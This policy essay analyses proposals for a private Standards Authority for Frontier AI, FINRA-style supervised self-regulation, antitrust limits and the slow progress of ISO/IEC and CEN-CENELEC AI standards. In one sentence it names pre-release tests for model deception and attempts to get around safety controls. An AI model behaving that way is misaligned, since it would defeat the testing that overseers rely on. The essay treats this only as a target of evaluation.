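Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all members of the Forum, plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI with more power than the Forum. It would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors, as Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The name is tentative, and the companies have not set out how they would enforce the standards. They modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. A government agency supervises FINRA and can rewrite its rules, but the Authority, as planned in September 2026, would not answer to any government body.

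### How the plan lost its supervisor

In April 2026 Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked at the White House budget office, proposed that the federal government regulate frontier AI through a supervised self-regulatory organisation. Such an organisation is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry, while a government agency approves or vetoes them. The idea spread quickly, according to Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation, and Google's white paper adopted FINRA's structure under the name "FARO". That month the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for a US-led coalition on AI rules, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

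The US government was improvising at the time. After the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI, and informal negotiations ended both restrictions. Officials were also negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, as Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* on 2 July.

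On 14 July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published his own proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It called for a US standards body modelled on FINRA, with federal oversight and funding mostly from industry. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The regulator in that plan would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA.

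That plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

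The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began their discussions before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The plan for a body without government oversight became public nine days later, with a launch date of late 2026 or early 2027. Most details of the plan come from people who spoke anonymously to The Information, so the final design may differ.

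Meanwhile, the White House chose a looser arrangement. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It covers internal controls, independent audits and review by a board committee at each company. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the administration announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

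In early December the White House added deadlines for the signatories. Each is to form a safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because the standards are internal, auditors could also end up checking six companies against six different sets of standards.

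The Authority's launch window remains open. On 30 November the heads of OpenAI were still proposing a starting point for shared safety standards, which suggests the three companies had not yet agreed on a full text.

### How FINRA works

FINRA's members are broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for their customers and for themselves. Membership is compulsory, and the members fund the organisation. Its rules have the force of law, and its own staff enforce them. A firm that disputes a decision can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing.

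The SEC must approve new rules and can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" existing ones, though Thomas notes that it rarely edits them. The threat of intervention probably accounts for much of its influence, because firms that expect the SEC to step in have a reason to write acceptable rules themselves.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors. Public governors cannot have any material business relationship with an industry member, while industry governors must have a current or recent one. If all ten industry governors vote together, they need one public governor to join them for a tie and two for a 12 to 10 majority. The ten represent rival firms and will often disagree, but they would probably vote together on a rule that raised costs for all of them.

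Government approval also gives the rules their legal force, because under the US private nondelegation doctrine a private body's rules cannot become law without it. According to Thomas, some courts have indicated that the government must be able to edit the rules as well as approve them. Without the SEC, FINRA's rules would therefore be only an agreement among its members.

### Hassabis's design

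Hassabis's standards body would first choose benchmarks and a threshold score to decide which models to examine. Any model that met the threshold would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". The body would encourage these labs to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff, protect their systems against intruders and fund safety research. Models below the threshold, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

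A Frontier Lab would then share each new model with the body for up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, signs of deception, and attempts to get around safety controls. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with tests related to national security. If a serious weakness emerged after release, the developer would work with the body to fix it.

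The tests would change about every three months, at least initially. The body would first write them in consultation with developers, and later its own staff would write held-out tests. This sequence would address the problem that ruined SWE-bench Verified, a coding test whose answers had leaked into training data. But developers would be helping to write the tests for their own models while the body's reputation was forming.

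The developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the testing had proved effective, US law could require a frontier model to pass before anyone deployed it in the American market. Hassabis says this step "could quickly follow" but gives no date and does not specify who would decide whether the testing was effective. A developer that disliked the results could argue for a long time that the method was not ready.

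Quarterly revision would be much quicker than anything the Forum has done. A failed test that was noticed at once would wait at most three months for the next revision, and six weeks on average if failures came at random times. Writing a replacement takes longer. METR took more than six months to replace its timed tasks. A body with the same drafting time and a three-month cycle would need at least two new sets of tasks in preparation at any moment. It could do that with enough staff, but it would have to start each replacement before the current test failed.

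The 30-day window is also tight, allowing one run of METR's timed tasks and perhaps a repeat. A trial in which novices attempt a long laboratory task with and without the model could easily take longer, and would have to start with an unfinished version of the model. Review before release also comes too late for the risk that a model speeds up its developer's own AI research, which begins as soon as staff use the model and may be months before the public can. Thomas would therefore test models that a developer keeps for internal use.

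Deciding membership by benchmark, as Hassabis proposes, has an advantage over deciding it by the scale of training. Thomas would start with any entity that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 floating point operations, the number of calculations used in training. Only a handful of models now on the market meet that threshold. He concedes that it measures the scale of training rather than capability. A company that trained a very capable model with less computation might fall below Thomas's threshold but would meet Hassabis's.

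But the threshold's effect depends on how the body updates the benchmarks "to keep pace" with AI. If the threshold score rises with the best models, a model that counts as frontier-class one year will fall below the threshold the next, though it is just as useful to an attacker. If the threshold tracked METR's time horizon, it would rise about tenfold in a year at the current doubling rate. A new developer could then release a model equal to last year's frontier without review. This is the same moving baseline problem, but it affects which models are covered instead of how risk is estimated. The body could avoid it by changing the tests while holding the level of danger constant, so that a model that once needed review would still need it.

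### Thomas's safeguards

Thomas thinks that, without pressure, a self-regulatory body's best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop. His main safeguard combines the powers of two existing supervisors. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the body that writes reliability rules for the electricity grid to propose a standard on a particular matter, but it cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The SEC can change FINRA's rules itself. Thomas would let the AI supervisor request a rule on a named topic by a legal deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was poor.

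The choice between a fixed and a moving baseline, which the Forum left open, shows how this might work. Suppose the supervisor asked for a rule within six months. Developers that preferred the moving baseline could no longer win by stalling, because the supervisor might then impose the fixed one, but those that preferred the fixed baseline could not be sure the supervisor would choose it. Both groups would have a reason to accept a compromise, such as reporting figures for both baselines.

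The second safeguard concerns who decides which companies are members. Members pay for testing and vote on the rules, so existing members would have an interest in setting the membership criteria to suit themselves. Thomas gives the decision to the supervisor, and the body can only advise. The supervisor would eventually replace the training threshold with a test of capability, and it could designate individual companies that had arranged their affairs to avoid membership.

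Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. The member companies would elect the industry governors, so no company would have a guaranteed seat. All governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas wants this protection because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. That leaves any supervisor open to political control, so independence would have to come from the private board.

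The rule for appointing new independent governors could weaken this design. A candidate would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors, which Thomas intends to produce people whom the industry respects. But on a board with ten industry governors, any five could block a candidate, and candidates with a record of strictness would be the easiest to block. The supervisor could veto a weak candidate but could not appoint a strong one whom the industry governors had blocked. For the first board, Thomas proposes a selection committee that includes representatives of government and civil society. The design would be safer if that committee also filled later vacancies.

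A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund the Authority, and they would pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set upper and lower limits for the charge as a share of spending on computing. Some of those suppliers, including Google, also develop frontier models. This is less of a problem than it would be in the Forum, because no company could threaten to stop paying.

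The body would enforce its standards mostly through examinations. Its examiners, separate from the staff who design the tests, would audit how a developer chose its data, trained its model and monitored it after release. The body could impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and the supervisor would handle large fines and suspensions. Both could act, so the body would know that the supervisor might take up a case it ignored. Thomas also suggests that the body license the safety officers who sign off on a developer's tests. An officer who signed a false report could then be barred from that role at any member company.

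The main drawback of these controls is delay. Every new rule would need the supervisor's approval, and Thomas wants public comment on the supervisor's requests and court review of disputes. If each revised test counted as a rule, approval could easily take longer than the three months between Hassabis's revisions. The two designs are compatible only if the supervisor approves the parts of the method that change slowly, such as who must test and what counts as severe harm, and lets the body replace tests and parameters within those limits. Neither author makes this distinction, and a developer that wanted to delay a harder test would try to have it classed as a rule.

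### Expertise and the money that pays for it

Industry engineers know more about frontier models than civil servants do and can draft rules faster, partly because of pay. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year and notes that Congress does not write laws that let civil servants earn that much. A staff of 100 such engineers would cost about $100 million a year, more than thirty times the Forum's 2025 revenue, and computing power for testing would be an additional cost. Thomas says Congress has repeatedly given self-regulatory bodies the freedom to hire, charge fees and skip slow procedures. It could in theory give a government agency the same freedom, but he says it never has.

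Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, who work at US think tanks, accept most of this but worry about the funding. (Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser of NIST, the federal standards institute.) In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, they compare the plan with credit ratings. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and the borrower pays for the rating, so a strict agency can lose customers to a more lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

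The comparison with credit-rating agencies fits some designs better than others. A bond issuer could choose between agencies, but a developer under a single compulsory body could not switch examiners, and under Thomas's levy it could not reduce its payment. It would have to exert any pressure through the board. A voluntary body is closer to the credit-rating model, because a member that disliked its results could leave and stop paying its fee.

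The comparison fits auditors best. Under the White House commitments, each company hires its own auditor and might not rehire a strict one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from an accreditation requirement. The Authority plans to certify auditors, which could stop companies from choosing lenient ones if certification depended on an auditor's record. But the audited companies would also run the body that issues the certificates.

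Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that public governors are enough. They report concern about "composition drift" at FINRA, in which changing conflicts of interest among the public representatives gradually shift the board's attention away from public priorities. AI may be more exposed to this than brokerage, because so few people understand frontier models and most of them work or have worked for developers. The Authority's working group has discussed several possible leaders, according to 李, including former US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and also advises CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The group had not approached everyone on the list. Under FINRA's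 definition, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board probably could not be a public governor, though that rule would not cover an adviser.

The alternative proposal divides the work between separately funded bodies. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Developers would pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public service would carry out the evaluations, such as the research organisation RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights. Each developer would sign a multi-year agreement linking its payments to model access, including access to unreleased models, so that it could not quietly withdraw its money or its models.

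The proposal takes the custodian's powers of drafting and judging away from the industry but still has it pay for the tools. This protects against capture better than a two-seat majority on a board. The proposal includes no source for the neutral money, and Thomas considers congressional appropriations unstable. But the specifications are the cheap part, since they need only a few dozen people and little computing power. A philanthropic foundation or a small government grant could plausibly cover them.

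Access to unreleased models would create another difficulty that FINRA never had. A finding that a model could help build a pathogen would itself be dangerous information. The body would hold such findings about every leading developer, along with its held-out tests, and Nguyen and colleagues expect it to become one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. They want three levels of disclosure from the first day: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They argue that without limits set in advance, the classified category would grow, leaving the public with only a rating that outsiders could not check.

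They also object to certifying a model only once, before release, because a certificate describes one model on one date and models change. They would instead certify a developer's testing process and continuous monitoring, and say that early results deserve only provisional confidence. This would suit the method's slowest layer, but a company can follow a good process and still release a dangerous model. Failing a test of the model itself would give a clear reason to hold it back. Hassabis's tests and continuous monitoring would work better together than either would alone.

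### Acceptance outside the United States

Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to resist an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. On 22 September, two days before the Authority's plans became public, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. Those governments may still use American tests, but they are unlikely to treat a certificate from three American companies as conclusive.

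Thomas's design would not reassure them, because foreign developers would have to follow the rules to sell in the United States but would have no vote and no seat. He argues that foreign nationals could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules. Foreign companies already list on US stock exchanges under rules they had no part in writing. This is a reasonable answer for companies, but Nguyen and colleagues ask for seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and Thomas's objection to giving commercial rivals votes does not apply to those groups.

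As a long-term solution, Google's white paper proposes that each country test its own companies' models and recognise the others' approvals, an approach Thomas endorses. The countries would have to trust one another's tests, so they would need either a common method or an agreed way of translating one result into another. A method controlled only by American companies would be a difficult starting point for that negotiation.

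### Meta, Nvidia and the developers of open models

Meta's Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Nvidia's Huang has also questioned new regulation of AI. Both companies have commercial reasons for concern, since Meta would have to follow rules that three rivals had drafted and Nvidia would sell fewer chips if testing slowed developers down. Both nevertheless signed the White House commitments, under which each company writes its own standards and picks its own auditor. Zuckerberg described those commitments as a start and said that more could follow.

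The Authority would begin with the three companies planning it, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but a shared method needs all the frontier developers. These three also belong to the Forum and signed the White House commitments. Meta has done both, while Amazon and Microsoft belong only to the Forum, and xAI and Nvidia have only signed the commitments.

According to 李, Meta and many developers of open models will probably not face the first round of assessments, though they could come under the standards later if their models reached a threshold that the Authority would set. Some people in the industry fear that the Authority would become a barrier to entry and exclude rivals, especially open-source developers, from the discussions that produce the standards. Hassabis would give open-source representatives seats on the board, but 李 reports that the Authority has yet to settle its membership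 rules.

Thomas replies that the cost of taking part is tiny beside the cost of frontier-scale computing. That depends on the size of the training budget. A hypothetical $5 million review would add half a per cent to a budget of $1 billion, but 10 per cent to a budget of $50 million. A small company that had found a cheap way to build a capable model would feel the cost most and have the least influence over the test. Public funding for the first review of a small developer's model would remove most of that burden without weakening the test.

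Open-weight models pose a different problem because the developer may be abroad, may have no reason to comply, and cannot take the model back. Thomas would therefore regulate whoever offers the model to customers in the United States. The supervisor would keep a register of models that had passed publicly funded tests, and companies could deploy only those. Each company would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not altered the model to weaken its safeguards or increase its dangerous abilities. Thomas admits that a determined individual could still run an unregistered model, but businesses account for most use, and the rule would apply to them.

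A body with no legal powers could do none of this. It could test an open model and publish the result, but could not stop a cloud company from offering that model. If members delayed a release and lost customers to an unregistered rival, they would have the same complaint that led companies to weaken their pledges to pause.

### Antitrust limits on what developers can agree

Competitors in the United States risk breaking the law when they agree to limit competition, even for a good purpose. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually accept technical standards after weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, so a shared test for biological risk would probably be legal. An agreement to delay products or slow down research is much closer to a restriction on output, which courts treat severely.

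Safety is a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers that defended a joint pause by saying that racing was dangerous would be making a similar argument. Hassabis wants his standards body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the danger became serious enough. Thomas wants Congress to pass an antitrust exception for cooperation on safety.

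Standards bodies can also be liable for how they interpret their own standards. In 1982 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the American Society of Mechanical Engineers after volunteers on its boiler code committee had issued an interpretation that helped one manufacturer against a smaller rival, Hydrolevel. The Authority would face a similar risk if engineers from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided that a competitor's model had failed.

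Antitrust law therefore gives some protection against a rule that shuts out rivals, but much less against one that is too lenient. A weak threshold saves every developer money and harms no competitor, so no company has a reason to sue, and the people who would bear the risk have no role in antitrust disputes.

### What disappears without a supervisor

Leaving out the government has advantages. The Authority could start within months, while Thomas's full design needs an act of Congress. It could change a test without an agency's approval. It would also be out of the reach of a president who wanted to weaken the rules or use them against a particular company. These points have some merit, since the administration has already used its powers against individual models without a settled procedure.

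But most of the safeguards in Thomas's design are powers of the supervisor. The table compares that design with the Authority as the companies planned it in September. Some details of the Authority are still undecided, so the right-hand column shows what follows from having no supervisor and no statute.

| Safeguard | Thomas's supervised body | The Authority without a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Law binds every frontier developer | Each company decides whether to join and can leave |
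| Who counts as a frontier developer | The supervisor decides | The Authority decides |
| Force of the rules | Law, after government approval | The members' agreement |
| A rule the members avoid writing | The supervisor sets a deadline, then writes the rule | Nobody can compel them to write it |
| A rule that is too weak | The supervisor can reject or change it | Nobody outside can change it |
| Failure to enforce | The supervisor can punish the body and act directly against the developer | The members would have to act against one another |
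| Funding | A compulsory charge with legal limits | Whatever the members agree to pay |
| Foreign and open-weight models | Cloud companies and deployers may offer only approved models | No control unless deployers agree |
| Antitrust | A legal exception for safety cooperation | Ordinary antitrust law |

A private body can still copy the majority of independent governors and the separation of testers from examiners by writing both into its founding statutes. Its members could later amend those statutes, however, unless they gave up that power when they founded the body. A private body can also copy the quarterly updates and held-out tests, which need money and skill more than legal authority. The Authority could therefore maintain tests well but thresholds poorly, because a threshold is useful only if it still applies to companies that would prefer to ignore it.

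California could enforce the Authority's standards, as it could the Forum's texts, against a company that had written them into its own framework. But the company could later remove them from its framework, and the state would have no say over what the standards contained.

Thomas suggests an intermediate step that would not need Congress. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, exempt from antitrust liability. The resulting body would submit its testing guidelines to CAISI for approval, and federal agencies could buy AI only from companies that followed them. This would restore outside approval, a legal basis for cooperation and a commercial reason to join. Meta and xAI might then see an advantage in taking part, but CAISI still could not write a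 rule that the members had refused to write. The plan would also need a White House willing to do more than it was in the summer, when the draft order for a supervised body failed.

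## Formal standards committees: ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC

Formal standards bodies already have procedures that governments accept and members from many countries, both of which the proposed Authority would lack. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards on subjects ranging from shipping containers to medical devices. Their members are national bodies, such as Germany's DIN. CEN and CENELEC do the same work for Europe, where the European Commission can attach legal benefits to their standards.

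ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, according to Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* CEN and CENELEC set up their own AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Chinese companies take part in both committees but have no place in the Frontier Model Forum or in the plans for the Authority. In January 2025, SC 42's chair was a vice-president of Huawei's research arm, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

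### How a standard is made

An ISO standard starts as a proposal, and the member countries vote on whether to take it up. Experts from the national bodies then draft it in a working group. The committee circulates and revises drafts until it reaches consensus. The national bodies vote on the result, with one vote per country, and ISO publishes it. In the text, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, which a company can ignore and still conform to the standard.

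The European procedure is similar, with a public enquiry before the formal vote. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that any stakeholder in a member country can comment during the enquiry, even without belonging to a national standards body.

An ISO project takes 18, 24 or 36 months. At the current pace, METR's time horizon would grow 32-fold in just 18 months. Once a standard is published, ISO reviews it every five years, while the IEC reviews its standards every three to twelve years.

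ISO and IEC also have faster routes. An outside organisation can write its own specification and submit it to them for approval, so the Forum could in principle submit its jailbreak scale. But Roberts and Ziosi found that these routes are still slow compared with AI development, and that their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for a company to steer the text.

### What the existing standards leave open

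ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to handle AI. Anthropic and other companies use it. The standard belongs to the method's slowest layer, the process rules, and a frontier developer could meet it without running any particular test for biological or cyber risk.

The European Commission also objects to the standard's notion of risk. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) explains that in 42001, risk means risk to the organisation, whereas in the EU's AI Act it means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. This matters for catastrophic risk because most of the harm from an engineered pandemic would fall on people with no connection to the developer. A company that counted only damage to its own objectives would leave most of that harm out.

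ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk, adapted from the general standard ISO 31000. It makes top management accountable and tells organisations to decide how they will define and measure consequences and likelihood, keep those measurements consistent, and consider how several risks might combine. Organisations choose the measurements themselves. Developers A and B in the earlier worked example could both follow this guidance and still produce estimates that differ by a factor of twenty, because it doesn't specify the comparison group for the uplift factor or how to count blocked attacks.

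*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and safety standards from other fields with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. It finds that the standards are more rigorous about assessing risk. Under the standards, an organisation should use its analysis to judge how likely and how severe the harm is. The companies' frameworks mostly go straight from a capability test to a set of safeguards, so nobody can tell whether a given tier for biological weapons represents as much danger as the same tier for AI research.

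Aviation regulators, for example, use an explicit criterion of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or roughly one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. A frontier developer could not honestly claim that precision, because aviation has decades of accident data and AI has no data on catastrophes. It could still give a range and say where the numbers came from.

Two rules from older safety standards would be useful right away. ISO 14971, on medical devices, lets a manufacturer reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after a systematic study of how the differences could affect the hazards. Under a similar rule for AI, a company that cleared a new model by comparing it with an older one would have to examine what the new model can do that the old one couldn't. The rule would not catch a mistake in the original analysis. ISO/IEC Guide 51 calls for evaluating risk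 both before and after safeguards. Doing the same for AI would give outsiders separate figures for the two most influential parameters, the uplift factor and the share blocked.

The frameworks cover matters specific to frontier AI better than the standards do. They include early warning signs that trigger deeper testing, outside testers, filters against misuse, and release in stages, which Ziosi and colleagues rarely found in the standards. The memo recommends that a future frontier standard combine the frameworks with the existing standards. It also recommends that the new standard require developers to justify their thresholds, explain how they combine the results of several tests, and state their baseline if they measure marginal risk. The baseline rule would show where the Forum's members disagree about baselines, but it would not settle the disagreement.

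Formal standards committees have barely begun work on a shared risk method for frontier AI. Roberts and Ziosi describe an update to SC 42's terminology standard that will add terms for advanced AI. The European Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, and it points developers to the EU's Code of Practice instead.

### Presumption of conformity

Companies have little reason to adopt most AI standards. Roberts and Ziosi contrast them with the standards that let railways or computer networks connect, which companies need for their products to work. A safety standard mainly protects other people, so the pressure to follow it has to come from outside the company.

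European law supplies that pressure through the presumption of conformity, under which a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A European standards body writes a harmonised standard at the European Commission's request, and the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if a company follows one, public authorities would have to prove that the company had broken the law.

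For example, the AI Act treats software for screening job applicants as high-risk and requires a company that sells it to have a quality management system. Without a harmonised standard, the company must work out what the Act's general wording means and defend its reading if a regulator disagrees. If there is a standard, the company can follow its clauses, and an annex shows which legal requirement each clause covers. The company may still choose another method, but it then gives up the presumption of conformity.

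The European Commission checks each standard before publishing the reference. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it said that a standard must, among other things, leave no room for arbitrary choices and have reproducible tests. The Forum's 2025 reports would meet neither requirement. After publication, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can withdraw the reference.

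A public authority therefore approves the standards, much as it would in Thomas's design for a supervised body, while private experts draft them. The presumption of conformity is Europe's strongest incentive for adoption, but the AI Act allows it for general-purpose models only through harmonised standards, Europe's slowest way of making rules. Following the Code of Practice does not confer it.

### The delays at JTC 21

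JTC 21's work on the AI Act is the best available test of that slowness. In May 2023, before the Act had passed, the Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records the first two deadlines for the standards. CEN and CENELEC set the third.

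| Deadline set in | Standards due by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | April 2025 | Missed |
| June 2025 | August 2025 | Missed |
| October 2025 | Last quarter of 2026 | One harmonised standard out in October 2026, the others still in development that month |

The only finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced the standard's Official Journal reference on 19 October 2026, about 41 months after the original request.

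The delay was partly due to JTC 21 having to write the first harmonised standards to cover fundamental rights as well as product safety. In *What happened*, adamleonsmith also cites the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European committees in memory. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that people unable to attend regularly would join late and reopen points on which the others had nearly agreed, so efforts to include more groups slowed the drafting further.

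A single dispute, over ISO/IEC 42001, delayed JTC 21 by more than a year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Large American technology companies wanted the committee to adopt it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and the committee went through it line by line to decide what could be kept.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) lists the emergency measures that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took in October 2025. A small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them for final comments. If the public enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and leave the enquiry comments for the next version.

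Under the last of these measures, a critic who pointed out during the enquiry that a requirement was too weak would see no change until after publication, when the weak version might already carry the presumption of conformity. *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (MLex, 2025) reported that leaders of several of the standards projects had asked the boards to restore the consensus process. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and promised to start on the next versions immediately after publication.

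On 29 May 2026 the Parliament and the Council adopted an amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postpones the high-risk rules. Its stated reasons include the missing standards. The rules for uses such as recruitment moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028.

So a late standard postponed the legal duty it was supposed to explain. This creates a bad incentive, because companies that want to put off compliance benefit from a slow committee. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of deliberately causing delays to keep the work at ISO. They offered no proof, and the committee's many members and the amount of new ground it had to cover could easily explain the delays.

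Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can bypass the committee and write "common specifications" itself when standards are missing or inadequate. It told the Ombudsman that it had no current plans to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Thomas relies on a similar power to keep an American self-regulatory body from stalling, but the European case suggests that companies won't take the threat seriously unless the supervisor has the staff and the will to carry it out. Karen Yeung and co-author Shaw would make common specifications the normal route for digital products that cause serious political disagreement, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*.

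The update lag continues after a standard is published. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, including Mistral, for *European AI Standards* and concluded that companies need at least twelve months to implement a standard. A company that takes twelve months would have needed the remaining standards by 2 December 2026 to be ready for the first of the new legal dates.

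Later updates would probably take less time than JTC 21's work has, since a revision starts from an agreed text and a standard on catastrophic risk would cover a narrower subject. But even half JTC 21's lag would be around twenty months, which is far too slow for updating tests and parameters.

### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else took part. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public sources, and found 143 people described as involved, either by themselves or by others.

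| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies made up 55 per cent of the experts on the list. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on it, Amazon had two and Google had at least one. The list is incomplete, and the group could not confirm every person's membership. The Commission said there were more than 200 experts and agreed that industry had the majority, which it called a functional feature of highly technical standards.

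The Commission later cited a different result to the Ombudsman. In a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The two figures may be compatible. If consultants described themselves as independents, and the 29 "others" were mostly officials and the like, the campaigners' list would put 62 per cent of the members outside industry. The dispute then depends on whom the consultants work for, which they don't have to disclose. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

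Defenders of formal standards reply that no single interest can control a process that depends on consensus and national votes. In their submission to the Ombudsman, CEN and CENELEC pointed to the enquiry, which is open to all interested parties, and to the formal vote of their members. These safeguards protect well against a company that is strong in one country, but less well against a multinational, which can join the national committee wherever it has an office. Corporate Europe Observatory found Microsoft staff regularly leading at least three national delegations, although a delegation leader must present the position the national committee has agreed. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, gives the corporate share of the national committees as 56 per cent in France, 50 per cent in the UK and 58 per cent in the Netherlands.

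Groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment have a legal right to take part and receive EU money, but they cannot vote. They can still have influence through other roles. For example, the small business group leads the working group that drafts the risk and quality management standards.

Finding time for standards work is harder than getting a seat on a committee. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. BusinessEurope (2026), an employers' federation, cites an official estimate that companies finance 93 to 95 per cent of European standardisation, at roughly €1 million per standard. But that money comes from thousands of companies in many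 sectors, so no single developer could threaten the budget by withdrawing, as a member of the Forum could.

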